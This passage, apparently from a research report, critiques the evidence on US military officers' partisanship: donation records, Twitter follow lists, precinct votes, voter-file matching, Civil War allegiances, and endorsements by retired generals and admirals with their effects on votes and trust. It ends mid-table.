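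Brown's assumption is sensible for drug use, since few soldiers would falsely admit to a habit that could end their careers. It is less safe for party affiliation. In a unit where everyone jokes about Democrats, a Democrat may claim to be an independent, and an independent may claim to be a Republican. If answers were truly private, the share who say they are Republicans could fall.

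## Donations, social media and votes as evidence of officers' politics

Officers give money to candidates, follow politicians online and register to vote, and much of this is public. Researchers can use such records without permission from the Pentagon, which according to Kim took earlier survey researchers months to obtain. The records can also cover generals, who rarely disclose their politics, and they don't depend on officers trusting a die roll to keep their survey answers private.

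Donation, social media and voter records seldom reliably identify someone as an officer, so researchers have to link them to names and ranks from another source. Officers who never donate, post or follow a politician give researchers nothing to measure, and they may include the strongest supporters of the nonpartisan norm.

### Who gives money

Federal campaign records list donors by name, with their self-reported occupation and employer, as Truthout's *Department of Defense military donors aid Democrats* explains. A researcher can search for people who wrote "U.S. Army," but a colonel may have written "government" or "logistics," and a "soldier" could be a private or a general. Published totals can also use broad categories. OpenSecrets (2025), a group that tracks political money, posted charts of giving by Navy and Air Force members that included retirees and reservists. To isolate serving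 officers, a researcher would have to check donors' names against a source such as the promotion lists sent to the Senate.

*Polarized Patriots* (2025), an article in *Armed Forces & Society*, argues that public data on officers' donations are likely to reveal partisan and ideological divides among the officers who donate. The restriction to donors matters because they are an unusual group.

Hill and Huber (2017), in *Representativeness and Motivations of the Contemporary Donorate*, matched a national survey to donation records. About one in ten of the registered voters (4,432 of 45,221) had a donation record. Within each party, donors were richer, older and better educated than other members, and their policy views were more extreme, even compared with primary voters. People were also more likely to give if they saw the two parties as far apart.

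If strong partisans are more likely to donate, donation records can make officers look more partisan than they are. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 officers, 400 are strong partisans, and 10 percent of them donate, compared with 1 percent of the other 600. The records would contain 46 donors, 40 of them strong partisans, so a group that is 40 percent strongly partisan would look 87 percent strongly partisan. If a bitter election doubled the rate of giving among the strong partisans, the figure would rise to 93 percent, and donors would look more polarized even though no officer had changed an opinion.

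News stories usually add up dollars rather than donors, which makes this evidence even weaker. The Los Angeles Times' *Military donors step left* (2007) reported that uniformed members gave about three quarters of their federal contributions to Republicans in the 2000 and 2002 elections but 59 percent in 2004, and that the share had stayed there since. This fits Dempsey's report that senior officers left the Republicans during the Iraq war. But the sums were tiny: Barack Obama, who had raised the most from uniformed donors for the coming presidential race, had received $27,000 from them. Federal records generally list only people who have given a campaign at least $200, so that money came from at most 135 people. Ron Paul, who led the Republicans in these donations, was the only candidate in the party's field who opposed the war, and some of the officers who gave to him may have been protesting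 against a Republican president.

In figures for 2008 relayed by CNAS (2008), a Washington think tank, 59 percent of all military contributions went to Republicans, but Obama received 57 percent of the money given to the two presumed presidential nominees. Yet John McCain was far ahead in that year's Military Times poll. These results are compatible because they describe different people. Obama's lead in donations was $55,000, which implies that the two candidates received roughly $390,000 between them, from at most 2,000 listed donors.

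A donation is fairly good evidence of which side a donor is on, but poor evidence of how far left or right the donor stands. Political scientists often place donors on a liberal-to-conservative scale by the candidates they fund. Hill and Huber compared one such score with donors' own answers on policy and found that the two were only weakly related within each party. Donation records should therefore reveal partisan divides among officers more reliably than ideological ones. They may be more useful for retired generals, whose names are easy to look up. *Not Putting Their Money Where Their Mouth Is* (Griffiths 2019) considers campaign contributions alongside presidential endorsements.

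### Five hundred officers on Twitter

Following a politician on social media is free and breaks no rule, so more officers do it than donate. In 2020 Kim looked for Army officers on Twitter (now X) by searching a hashtag popular with service members and browsing the follower lists of Army units and leaders. He confirmed their names and ranks through LinkedIn and Google, and kept the first 500 he could identify, including 68 generals.

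For each officer he counted how many Republican and Democratic members of Congress the officer followed, and added Joe Biden to the Democrats. An officer who followed more Republicans than Democrats had a Republican "tilt," and vice versa. He left Donald Trump out of the count, because an officer has good professional reasons to follow the commander in chief. The results, in percent, were:

| | More Democrats | Equal numbers | More Republicans | Only Trump | No politicians |
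| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lieutenants and captains | 14 | 8 | 27 | 19 | 32 |
| Majors to colonels | 23 | 11 | 22 | 17 | 27 |
| Generals | 7 | 4 | 37 | 12 | 40 |
| All 500 | 19 | 9 | 25 | 17 | 30 |

Overall, 56 percent had no partisan tilt. Among the 268 who followed at least one politician besides Trump, 47 percent tilted Republican, 35 percent tilted Democratic and 18 percent had no tilt.

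Leaving out Trump was reasonable, but it greatly affects the result. If the officers who followed only him counted as Republicans, Republicans would outnumber Democrats by at least 42 to 19 percent instead of 25 to 19. Some of those officers surely were Republicans, but the data can't distinguish them from officers who followed him because he was their commander in chief.

Other follows are ambiguous too. An officer from Texas who followed the state's two senators, both Republicans, would be measured as leaning Republican even if the only reason was to get news from home. Kim argues that people mostly follow politicians they agree with, because reading the others takes effort and attention. That is probably true on average, but most of these officers followed so few politicians that one or two follows could decide an officer's result.

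The strength of each tilt is harder to interpret. Kim subtracted the number of Democrats each officer followed from the number of Republicans and called a difference of 13 or more "strong." Only 4 percent of the 268 had a strong tilt in either direction, which he presents as reassuring. But more than 200 of them followed fewer than ten politicians, so they could not have reached 13. The score also depends on how many politicians an officer follows. An officer who follows 30 Republicans and 20 Democrats scores 10 and counts as a "firm" Republican, while one who follows five Republicans and no Democrats counts as a "weak" one, though most people would guess that the second officer is more partisan.

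Majors and lieutenant colonels tilted slightly Democratic, by 65 officers to 51, which was surprising because earlier surveys had found more Republicans at these ranks than among junior officers. But if the two parties were equally popular, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Kim also points out that Twitter's users were younger and more liberal than the public, so the officers there were probably more Democratic than the rest of the Army. The Republican lead among generals, at 37 to 7 percent, is much too large to be due to chance, though only about 30 generals tilted either way.

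Kim then collected 61,158 posts by 56 officers who followed at least ten politicians. Eight Duke undergraduates classified 1,741 of the posts as liberal, 497 as conservative and the other 96 percent as nonpartisan. The partisan posts still averaged about 40 per officer, but the sample included only the officers who followed the most politicians.

It is unclear how accurately the students sorted the posts. Kim re-sorted some of the posts himself and reports 96 percent agreement with the students. If that figure refers to individual posts, it is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a student who marked every post "nonpartisan" would have agreed with him about as often. A better test would count agreement only on posts that Kim or the student thought political.

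The categories are also debatable, because support for Black Lives Matter or for gay and transgender rights counted as liberal even though the Army's leaders were publicly promoting diversity that summer. Only one of the six generals in this group leaned either way in posts, and that one leaned liberal. Kim suspects that such generals were endorsing inclusion and diversity, which an officer could do by repeating the official message.

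The most useful result comes from comparing what these 56 officers posted with whom they followed:

| | Followed more Democrats | Followed more Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officers | 31 | 25 |
| Of these, posts showed no political side | 4 | 11 |

The Republican-leaning officers were much quieter. Of these 25 officers, 14 took a side in their posts, but only eight officers in the whole group posted mostly conservative messages, so at least six of the Republican-leaning officers posted mostly liberal ones. Kim suggests that officers wanted approval from a largely liberal audience. Judged by posts alone, the group had four liberals for every conservative, while the follow lists suggest a split of 31 to 25.

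Follow lists therefore seem to be better evidence of officers' private preferences, and posts better evidence of their public conduct. Kim also describes a third measure, from earlier work by Michael Robinson, that scored generals by which politicians followed them. Mark Milley, then on active duty, scored near the center, while retired generals with careers in television or politics scored further to the left or right. This measure shows which politicians are interested in a general, which is useful for studying politicization but is only indirect evidence of what the general thinks.

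### Defense accounts in India

In *Closed Ranks*, Seth, De and colleagues (2022) used follow lists to study military opinion in India. They started from 15 accounts connected to the armed forces, collected the accounts these followed, kept those with words such as "army" or "commander" in their profiles, and repeated the process. After removing foreigners, they had about 1,300 accounts of four kinds: official accounts, self-described veterans, relatives of people who had served, and others such as analysts and fan pages.

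Most accounts leaned towards the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the governing party of Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Seth and colleagues measured this lean as the share of politicians an account followed who belonged to the BJP. Using a share avoids Kim's problem of rewarding quantity, but an account that follows only one politician will always look completely partisan.

The BJP's politicians also included the prime minister and the defense minister, whom anyone interested in the armed forces might follow. Kim excluded Trump for this reason, but the Indian measure counts every politician. Suppose a veteran follows Modi, the defense minister, the home minister and one opposition leader. The BJP's share of those four accounts is 75 percent, but it falls to zero if the three ministers are excluded. Before treating the lean as partisan, a researcher should recalculate it without the office-holders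 or check whether it changes when another party governs.

The way the sample grew may also have biased it, because people tend to follow others like themselves. A search that begins with 15 accounts and moves outward through their follow lists can end up in one political circle. Kim's browsing had a milder form of the same problem.

The study also contains little direct evidence about serving officers. According to Seth and colleagues, Indian military personnel on active duty do not identify themselves on public accounts unless they are speaking in an official role. The accounts studied posted in English, which suggests that they came from officers' families more than from those of enlisted soldiers. The researchers hope that veterans' posts give some indication of the views of people still serving. They may, but a veteran may have retired decades ago, and only a minority of people in any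 group enjoy arguing about politics online.

Seth and colleagues are more convincing about politicians. Veterans addressed a wide range of politicians, while politicians mostly addressed a handful of popular defense accounts. Politicians' posts got more retweets than usual when they addressed these accounts, so they apparently benefited from the military's prestige. The data can't establish the researchers' further claim of an "effective capture" of the defense accounts by the ruling party, because the veterans may have preferred the BJP before any politician paid attention to them.

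### Election results around bases

In 2020 the Trump campaign claimed that a suspiciously low Republican vote on and near military bases was a sign of fraud. In *Base Assumptions*, Lupton and Teigen (2025) used 16 years of data and three methods to test the underlying assumption that these places reliably vote Republican. Some bases leaned Republican and others Democratic, but the vast majority showed no partisan pattern.

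This refutes the argument for fraud, but it doesn't follow that officers are evenly divided. Most service members are not officers, and the people who vote near a base also include spouses, retirees and civilians with no ties to the military. Many officers instead vote absentee in their home states.

Suppose 1,000 people vote in a precinct beside a base, 100 of them officers, and 550 choose the Republican. If every officer voted Republican, 50 percent of the other voters did too. If no officer did, 61 percent of the others did. Both figures are ordinary for an American precinct, so the result is compatible with any level of Republican support among the officers, from none to unanimous. Precinct results would start to show how officers vote only if officers cast most of the votes, which is true of hardly any precincts.

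A change in a military base's vote between elections is weak evidence that service members changed their politics. Lupton and Teigen cite a 2021 article in The Economist with the headline "Military bases swung hard away from Republicans in 2020." Service members move every few years, so many of the people who lived on a base in 2016 had left by 2020, and its vote could have swung even if no one changed sides.

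### Matching names to the voter file

Individual voter registration records include a party in many states, and they cover far more people than donation records do. *VRscores*, a dataset released for research on workplaces, links registrations to online career profiles for 24.5 million workers at more than 534,000 employers. The profiles come from LinkedIn, according to the University of Michigan's *What our workplaces reveal about political division*. Many officers also have LinkedIn profiles, so a similar match could in principle cover thousands of them.

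Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026), in *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, matched newspaper journalists to voter records by name. They took the names of 33,571 journalists from bylines and searched for each first and last name among voters in the state where the newspaper had its headquarters. If every voter with that name had the same party registration, they assigned it to the journalist. If the registrations differed, they left the journalist unmatched.

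This produced 10,670 matches, or 32 percent. Of those, 51 percent were Democrats, 21 percent Republicans and 27 percent had no party.

The rule is sensible, but it favors people with rare names and, less obviously, whichever group is largest in the state. In an invented state, 40 percent of voters are Democrats, 30 percent are Republicans and 30 percent have no party. If people who share a name choose their registrations independently, this happens:

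| Voters with the same name | Chance that all have the same registration | Democrats among those who match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 40% |
| 2 | 34% | 47% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 68% |

The rule can also match the wrong person. A journalist who works in New York but votes in New Jersey may be matched to a stranger in Brooklyn and assigned that person's party. Such errors make a group's party split look more like that of the average voter. In a survey that Boxell and colleagues cite, Democratic journalists outnumbered Republican ones by four to one, compared with about 2.4 to one in their match. The survey covered different journalists and asked about party identification instead of registration, but wrong matches would also have reduced the Democratic lead in the matched data.

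Officers would be harder to match than journalists because they move so often. A captain at Fort Bragg may still be registered in Ohio, and a search of North Carolina's voters would find either nobody or someone else with the same name. A nationwide search would include Ohio but also return many more people with the captain's name, and officers with common names would almost never satisfy the rule. The captain might also appear twice if an old registration in Georgia had not been removed. Middle names and approximate ages would help a good deal.

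Suppose an officer corps is 60 percent Republican and 20 percent Democratic, with the rest unaffiliated. If 30 percent of the officers are wrongly matched to random voters from a state that is 30 percent Republican and 40 percent Democratic, the matched records will be about 51 percent Republican and 26 percent Democratic. The ratio of Republicans to Democrats will then appear to be about two to one, when it is actually three to one.

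Even perfect matching would not solve the problem of unaffiliated registration. Some states, including Virginia, have traditionally not recorded party, so the files would list no party for the many officers who vote there. Elsewhere, an officer who always votes Republican may register without a party because the record is public. Lieutenant Colonel Walsh, the hypothetical officer who registered as a Republican at nineteen, might drop the affiliation after becoming a colonel but keep voting as before. If many officers did the same because they wished to appear less partisan, the files would show a less partisan officer corps even though their voting had not changed.

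### The choice West Point graduates made in 1861

Officers give up little when they make a political donation or register with a party. By contrast, West Point graduates who meant to fight in the Civil War had to choose an army when it began, and they could lose their careers, homes or lives if they chose wrong. In *Peer Influence on West Point Cadets' Civil War Allegiances*, Guo, Jackson and Jia (2026) traced 1,638 men who graduated between 1820 and 1860, mainly through a biographical register of the academy's graduates.

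Among the graduates who fought, 91.9 percent of the 540 from free states joined the Union, compared with 36.1 percent of the 388 from slave states. The other 710 graduates, some of whom had died by then, joined neither army.

Nobody surveyed these men before the war, so their home states have to stand in for their preferences. Home state was a strong but far from perfect predictor of which side they took. About 140 graduates from slave states fought for the Union, and about 250 fought against it.

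Classmates influenced whether slave-state graduates joined the Union. The mix of free-state and slave-state cadets changed from year to year with the nominations and entrance examinations, so cadets had little control over whom they studied with. This let Guo and colleagues compare men from similar places who happened to have different classmates. Five more free-state cadets among 40 classmates raised a slave-state graduate's chance of joining the Union by 5.4 percentage points. Men from free states joined it almost regardless of their classmates, presumably because their background and their oath both gave them reason to.

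The effect nearly disappeared among men who owned slaves or came from places where slaves were a very large share of the population. It was stronger among those who had stayed in the Army after graduating and those who had fought beside free-state classmates in the Mexican-American War. Slave-state men who chose the Union were less likely to become generals than those who chose the Confederacy, but also less likely to die in the Civil War.

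Choosing between two governments is very different from deciding whether to carry out one partisan order, and slavery divided these officers more deeply than party registration divides officers now. Still, this is a record of what several hundred officers did when their background conflicted with their duty, which no questionnaire can provide. It doesn't establish how classmates influenced an officer's choice. They may have changed his mind about the Union years earlier, or he may simply have been unwilling to fire on his friends.

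## Endorsements by retired generals and admirals

Most retired generals and admirals stay out of elections. Since 1988, however, some have publicly endorsed presidential candidates, and campaigns have competed to list the most endorsers. These officers no longer command anyone, but their endorsements are probably the most visible partisan acts connected with the American military.

### From one admiral to lists of hundreds

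In *Military Campaigns*, Golby, Dropp and Feaver (2012) date the modern practice to 1988, when P.X. Kelley, a retired commandant of the Marine Corps, backed George H.W. Bush in a primary. An endorsement in 1992 drew far more attention, when William Crowe, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, backed Bill Clinton along with 21 other retired generals and admirals. Clinton needed help to look like a commander in chief, and Crowe had served under Bush, his opponent. According to *Speaking Out*, Crowe wrote in a memoir that he endorsed Clinton partly to dispel the idea that all officers were Republicans.

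Bush responded with endorsements of his own, and later campaigns tried to beat each other's totals. Richard Danzig, who organized Barack Obama's effort in 2008, compared the contest to an arms race, in which it is risky for one side to disarm alone. These are the main counts:

| Election | Republican candidate | Democratic candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | some for Bush, no agreed count | 22 for Clinton |
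| 2000 | about 85 for Bush | no agreed count for Gore |
| 2008 | more than 300 for McCain | a handful for Obama |
| 2012 | about 500 for Romney | 5 for Obama |
| 2016 | 88 for Trump | 110 for Clinton |
| 2020 | 235 for Trump | at least 22 for Biden |
| 2024 | more than 200 for Trump | more than 230 for Harris |

The 2008 figures come from Good Authority's *Three things to know about military endorsements for the 2020 campaign* (2020). Totals can also grow during a campaign. Hillary Clinton's first list in 2016, for example, had 95 names.

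The 2020 endorsement figures for Trump and Biden are not comparable. Texas Insider's *235 Retired Military Officers Publicly Endorse President Trump for Re-Election* counted only retired officers. GBH's *Nearly 500 National Security Experts Endorse Biden for President* (2020) described a letter from 489 people, many of them civilians, and gave a separate count only for the 22 four-star officers. Both 2024 totals come from the organizers' own announcements, in National Security Leaders for America's *741 Bipartisan National Security Leaders, Including Over 230 General and Flag Officers* and Soldier Systems' *Over 200 Retired Flag Officers Endorse Trump Citing National Security Concerns* (2024).

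About 7,500 retired generals and admirals are alive at any time. The two endorsement lists in 2012 included just under 7 percent of them, and those in 2024 included about 6 percent. Between 2004 and 2016, 1,041 different people endorsed a candidate. That is 14 percent of 7,500, but the actual share was lower because new people retired as older ones died, so many more than 7,500 people were retired generals or admirals at some point in those twelve years.

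### Who signs, and why

Griffiths and Olivia Simon compiled those 1,041 names, who had made 1,340 endorsements, and matched them to campaign donation records. Because endorsements are free and public, while donations cost money and get little notice, the comparison was meant to help separate three motives: personal gain, political belief and solidarity with friends. Donors, Navy officers and officers who had retired at higher ranks were more likely to endorse. Griffiths and Simon judged that about 10 endorsers were motivated by personal gain, 193 by political belief and the rest, about 838, by solidarity.

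Griffiths later put this more strongly in Defense One's *Let's Use Peer Pressure to End Political Endorsements by Retired Generals*, writing that some 81 percent had endorsed after a nudge from their peers. The 838 are 80.5 percent of the endorsers, so his figure seems to describe the same leftover group rather than a separate count of people whose friends had asked them. The direct evidence of peer influence is eight interviews, in which every officer described a request from a friend.

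A retired officer who endorses a candidate at a friend's request may still be acting on political belief. Suppose a retired rear admiral has voted Republican for forty years but never donated to a campaign. A Naval Academy classmate asks the admiral to sign an endorsement of Mitt Romney, and the admiral agrees. Because there is no donation on record, a researcher could easily attribute the signature to solidarity. Yet the admiral would have refused the same classmate's request to endorse Obama, so the choice of candidate reflects the admiral's politics, although the friendship explains why this admiral signed when others didn't.

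### What 23 retired officers thought

For *Speaking Out*, Brooks, Robinson and Urben asked retired generals and admirals directly about their reasons. They sent an online questionnaire to 39 people in December 2020 and January 2021, and 23 completed it. Eighteen had served in the Army and nine had reached four stars. Thirteen were independents, six were Republicans and one was a Democrat.

The researchers found these people through their own contacts and deliberately included some who had been outspoken. About a third had endorsed a candidate, roughly six times the share among all retired generals and admirals. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the other 7,500, but the written comments show how people who face this choice think about it.

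Respondents generally agreed that unspoken codes of conduct limit what retired officers should say about domestic politics, though less strictly than for serving officers. They disagreed about when the limits apply. One thought that three- and four-star officers should agree before promotion never to comment unless they run for office. Others cited their right to free speech. Another observed that most retired officers would approve of speaking out against Nazi Germany, but that this example is too extreme to help with ordinary cases.

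Roughly two in five of the retired officers mentioned recent events, such as the forcible clearing of protesters from Lafayette Square, near the White House, in June 2020. Many felt that their oath to the Constitution required them to speak in exceptional circumstances. One had endorsed a candidate for the first time because President Trump had questioned whether he would accept the election result.

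Of the 23 people, about seven (32 percent) had endorsed a candidate, and about 16 (71 percent) said that endorsing made them uncomfortable. The two groups might not overlap at all, so these figures don't show that many were breaking a rule they believed in.

The answers about peer pressure are harder to believe. Sixty-nine percent of respondents said a fellow retired officer had urged them to endorse someone, and 46 percent said one had urged them not to. Yet respondents rated peer pressure as the least important influence on their decisions, well behind the Constitution and their own morals. Brooks and her coauthors suspect social desirability bias, since defending the Constitution is a more respectable reason than doing a friend a favor. If they are right, the survey is easier to reconcile with Griffiths and Simon's conclusion.

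No respondent reported that fellow retired officers had reacted mostly negatively to their choice. That is a bad sign for a norm that depends on disapproval, though the result may partly reflect retired officers choosing friends who agree with them.

### Judging the strength of the norm

Between a robust norm and a dead one, *Speaking Out* places a contested norm, which officers accept inconsistently and sometimes break. The researchers propose four indicators:

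| Indicator | Robust | Contested | Dead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retired generals and admirals endorse candidates | rarely | occasionally | frequently |
| They publicly criticize elected leaders | rarely or never | occasionally | frequently |
| They are uncomfortable speaking out on politics | most are | some are | most are comfortable |
| Serving officers approve of their political speech | most disapprove | opinion is split | most approve |

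The norm against endorsements by retired generals and admirals appears to be contested. About 5 percent of them endorse candidates, and the think tank New America found 230 who had spoken out against Trump during his first term. Serving officers were divided on whether retired generals should express political views.

The framework is useful because it lets researchers decide in advance what would count as decline, but it doesn't define "rarely" or "occasionally" numerically. A rate of one person in twenty could fit either term, and the researchers chose "occasionally" partly because recent endorsements had been so prominent. The results on discomfort also fit more than one column. Most respondents were uncomfortable with endorsements and rallies, which suggests a robust norm, but few minded writing opinion articles about politics or the military.

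### Effects on votes

Golby and his coauthors tested whether military support wins votes. In July 2012 they surveyed 2,517 registered voters, divided at random into three groups of about 840. One group was simply asked how they would vote. The others first read that, according to recent reports, "most members of the military and veterans" supported Obama or Romney. The results, in percent, were:

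| What voters had read | Obama, all voters | Romney, all voters | Obama, independents | Romney, independents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 45 | 41 | 32 | 42 |
| The military supports Obama | 48 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| The military supports Romney | 48 | 40 | 36 | 43 |

There was no significant overall shift. Obama did three points better whichever candidate the military supposedly preferred, which looks like chance. But the margin of error on such a comparison is about 5 points, so the experiment could not rule out a small effect.

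The nine-point gain for Obama among independents attracted the most attention. The gain was 14 points among independents who did not follow foreign policy closely. When the researchers also counted voters who were only leaning towards a candidate, the nine-point gain fell to four points and was no longer statistically significant.

In a shorter account of the study, Golby, Dropp and Feaver describe these voters as "pure" independents, who made up about 12 percent of the sample. Each group therefore had only about 100 of them, which gives a margin of error of about 13 points by the simplest calculation, so the nine-point gain could be due to chance. A real gain of that size would add about one point nationally, which is too little for this experiment to detect but enough to decide a close election.

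A repeat of the 2012 experiment in October 2020 makes chance a less likely explanation for its result. Golby and Feaver reported in Good Authority, a political science website, that Joe Biden gained nearly ten points among independents who read that the military supported him. Voters as a whole again did not shift. This time some groups read about "most retired admirals and generals" instead of "most members of the military," and the effects were about the same. This answers one objection to the 2012 experiment, that it had not mentioned generals.

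Only the Democratic candidates clearly benefited from the endorsements. The researchers argue that this is because voters expect the military to prefer Republicans, so its support for a Democrat gives them new information.

Both experiments probably exaggerate the effect of a real endorsement list. A campaign with 200 signatures can't truthfully claim the support of most retired generals, and its opponent usually has a list too. However, voters in the experiments read one sentence once, while a campaign can repeat its message for months.

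### Effects on trust in the military

An endorsement could fail to win votes and still damage the military's reputation. In the 2012 experiment, 77 percent of voters had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, whether or not they had read about its support for a candidate. Voters who had read about this support were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to think that most members of the military were violent, racist or homophobic.

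Later experiments found larger effects by looking at each party separately. When Golby and Feaver told Democrats that the military was favoring the Republicans, their ratings of its competence, ethics and honesty fell by 10 to 16 points. Republicans' ratings fell by 11 to 15 points when they were told it was favoring the Democrats. People whose own party benefited mostly kept their opinion of the military or raised it slightly. Averaging across both parties hides part of this drop, which may be one reason the 2012 experiment found no change in confidence.

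In *Danger Close*, Robinson (2018) tested how partisan activity affects people's views of retired senior officers. More than 1,000 respondents read a short biography of one such officer. In some versions the officer had done nonpartisan research since retiring, and in others the officer had endorsed candidates and appeared on partisan cable networks. Respondents whose politics opposed the partisan officer's found that officer less credible than the nonpartisan one, while those who shared the officer's politics found the officer slightly more credible. Reading about a partisan officer from the other side also lowered respondents' opinion of the military as a whole.

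Respondents then learned that the officer favored a preemptive strike on North Korea's nuclear program. Support for the strike was lower when the officer had a partisan past. A general who endorses a candidate may therefore become less persuasive on military questions, where the general's experience is most relevant.

In the dissertation on which the article draws, Robinson concluded that people object mainly to generals who support the other side. Many scholars had assumed that the public disapproves of political generals on principle. If Robinson is right, an endorser who hears only from people of their own party may be unaware of the harm.

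These experiments measured opinions minutes after people read something, so they don't show how long the effect lasts. Many voters may never notice an endorsement. In Golby and Feaver's surveys, nearly 60 percent either had never heard of Jim Mattis and David Petraeus, two of the best-known retired generals, or did not know whether they were still serving. But about 60 percent also thought that retired officers' views reflect those of people on active duty at least somewhat closely, so the harm from an endorsement could extend to officers who took no part in it.

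In *The Military and the Election*, Lee (2024) argues that the risk to the military's reputation is real but that the evidence is not yet definitive. She notes that Griffiths, who wants endorsements to stop, has also argued that existing studies don't show serious damage to civil-military relations. More than three quarters of Americans had high confidence in the military in 2012, the year of Romney's record list of endorsements.

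### Whether retired officers should endorse

Critics object above all to the use of rank, which campaigns want because it implies that the military approves of the candidate. They also worry that a president who expects serving generals to join the opposition after retiring may confide in them less, or promote the ones who seem loyal.

Miller (2020) writes in *Generals & General Elections* that after losing to Clinton, Bush told Colin Powell, Crowe's successor as chairman, that he was disappointed in Crowe, whom he had offered another term. Miller suggests that if Bush had won, his resentment might have affected how he treated Powell, who had endorsed nobody.

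Defenders reply that retired officers have the same right to speak as other citizens and know more than most about defense. They add that Washington, Grant and Eisenhower went from general to president without harming the republic, so signing an endorsement should do no harm either. Danzig had reservations about asking for endorsements but saw no sign that they had reduced trust between political appointees and serving officers.

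Miller finds the argument from expertise weak in practice because, when each side has a long list of generals, voters learn only that generals disagree. The comparison with Eisenhower also overlooks a difference in scrutiny. Charles Dunlap, a retired major general, wrote in Duke University's *Should retired generals and admirals be organizing into partisan groups to influence the election?* (2024) that candidates face relentless scrutiny of their records and reasons, while officers on a list face almost none. He would prefer that officers who feel they must endorse do so individually. They could also resign their commissions and give up their titles and pensions, but Dunlap has never seen a retired general or admiral do that.

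The argument that retired officers have a duty to warn is harder to answer. In September 2024, ten retired senior officers called Trump "a danger to our national security and democracy," according to FBC News' *Ex-US military leaders back Harris, call Trump a danger* (2024). If they were right, keeping quiet to protect a norm would have been a poor choice. But both sides can make this argument. The officers who endorsed Trump in 2020 called that election the most important in the country's history and warned of socialism and Marxism. An exception for emergencies would not restrain officers who consider every presidential election an emergency.

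Urben (2020), in *Generals Shouldn't be Welcome at These Parties*, suggests a more workable distinction between endorsing candidates and commenting on the proper use of the military. Two former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs, Michael Mullen and Martin Dempsey, oppose endorsements but condemned the use of troops against peaceful protesters in 2020. They spoke about a subject they know well and didn't tell anyone how to vote. Even this kind of dissent has drawbacks. In War on the Rocks, Brooks and Robinson found no obvious right answer to whether retired officers should have spoken out that summer.

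### Peer pressure, a pact or a law

Mullen and Dempsey have asked retired officers to stop endorsing candidates, apparently with little success. The number of endorsements fell in 2016, but Griffiths attributes the drop more to Trump's unusual candidacy than to these appeals, and by 2024 the number had risen again. Griffiths proposes an open letter against endorsements, signed by 1,000 retired generals and admirals. If most people endorse because a friend asks, friends might also persuade them not to. The letter would need about twice as many signatures as Romney's record list, and most of the potential signers prefer to stay out of public arguments.

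Golby and his coauthors would also penalize prominent endorsers by excluding them from the private briefings, mentoring and consulting work that keep retired generals close to the military. They suggest a pact between the campaigns, modeled on the rules for presidential debates, to keep retired officers out of conventions and advertisements. Each campaign would lose little, since rival lists of endorsers probably cancel each other out. But the pact would not bind outside groups, which gathered the 2024 lists described above.

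Retired officers who draw a pension remain subject to military law, but neither the Article 88 ban on contemptuous words nor Directive 1344.10 prevents an ordinary endorsement. Miller proposes clearer disclaimers and limits on the use of titles. If those failed, Congress could require officers to promise, before becoming generals or admirals, not to endorse anyone for eight years after retiring. The rule that former officers must normally wait seven years to become defense secretary is a rough precedent. The promise would not bind people who have already retired, so lists of endorsers could continue to appear for many years.

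A recent case suggests that the courts may resist wider limits on retirees' speech. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, over a video about service members' right to refuse illegal orders, and began proceedings that could have reduced his retired rank and pay. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees' Speech?* explains that Kelly could face such action because retirees can be recalled to duty and disciplined.

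In *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026), Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Kelly. The government had argued that service members have weaker free-speech rights than civilians, but Leon wrote that no court had ever extended this principle to retirees, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon attempt to reduce Mark Kelly’s retired military rank*. The government appealed. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* reported that, at a hearing in May, one of the appeals judges said the court was unlikely to decide what test applies to retirees in general. Kelly is also a sitting senator and had not endorsed a candidate, so even a final victory for him might not settle whether Miller's promise would be constitutional.

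### What the lists reveal about serving officers

The lists are a nearly useless guide to the politics of serving officers. If they worked like a poll, support for the Republican candidate would have fallen from 99 percent in 2012 to 44 percent in 2016, a far larger swing than any survey of officers has found. The totals depend heavily on which campaign tries hardest, whose friends do the asking and how comfortable retired officers feel with the candidate. In early 2020, Griffiths used the record since 1988 to predict about 300 endorsements for Trump and 35 for the Democrat. Trump got 235, and Biden got 22 from four-star officers alone.

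Surveys are a better guide to what serving officers think of the practice. In 2009, 68 percent of Army officers surveyed agreed that it is proper for retired generals to express their political views in public, compared with 49 percent of the Army officers in the 2017–20 survey of officers and cadets. Urben suggests that the 2016 convention speeches may have made some officers less accepting of this. Michael Flynn, a retired lieutenant general, led chants of "lock her up" against Clinton at the Republican convention. John Allen, a retired general, appealed to serving troops at the Democratic convention to join him in supporting her.

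Unlike the 2009 survey, the later one did not use a random sample. But opinions in the later survey hardly varied with rank or party, so the change in respondents probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The question also covers more than endorsements. An officer who would welcome a retired general's article on the defense budget but object to the general appearing at a party convention could reasonably have answered either way.

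## Public opinion and the dispute over who politicizes the military

Pollsters survey the public about the military far more often than anyone surveys officers, but the public's answers are a poor guide to officers' views. In the TISS survey of 1998–99, 44 percent of the public but fewer than one in ten officers thought that high-ranking officers, rather than civilian officials, should have the final say on using force. About 84 percent of the public and 40 percent of officers thought service members should be allowed to express their political views publicly like any other citizen.

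Polls are more useful for studying politicization, because under Urben's definition a military is politicized if people merely see it as aligned with a party. But pollsters usually ask how much "confidence" people have in the military, and someone can have great confidence in a military they think is on their side.

### Deference and the president's party

In June 2019, during Donald Trump's first term, the political scientists Ronald Krebs, Robert Ralston and Aaron Rapport surveyed 1,921 Americans online. They asked what a president should do after disagreeing with senior officers about a proposed military mission. Nearly 40 percent thought the president should approve a mission that the officers supported, even if the president didn't think it was worthwhile. Just over half wanted the president to drop a mission he or she favored if the officers objected to it.

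Although Republicans trusted the military more than Democrats did, 40 percent of Republicans wanted the president to give way to officers' objections, compared with 58 percent of Democrats. People who greatly distrusted the military were more willing than those who greatly trusted it to let it overrule the president, apparently because many of them distrusted Trump even more.

The researchers also repeated a question from 2013, when Barack Obama was president. These are the shares who thought that a president at war "should basically follow the advice of the generals":

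| | Democrats | Republicans |
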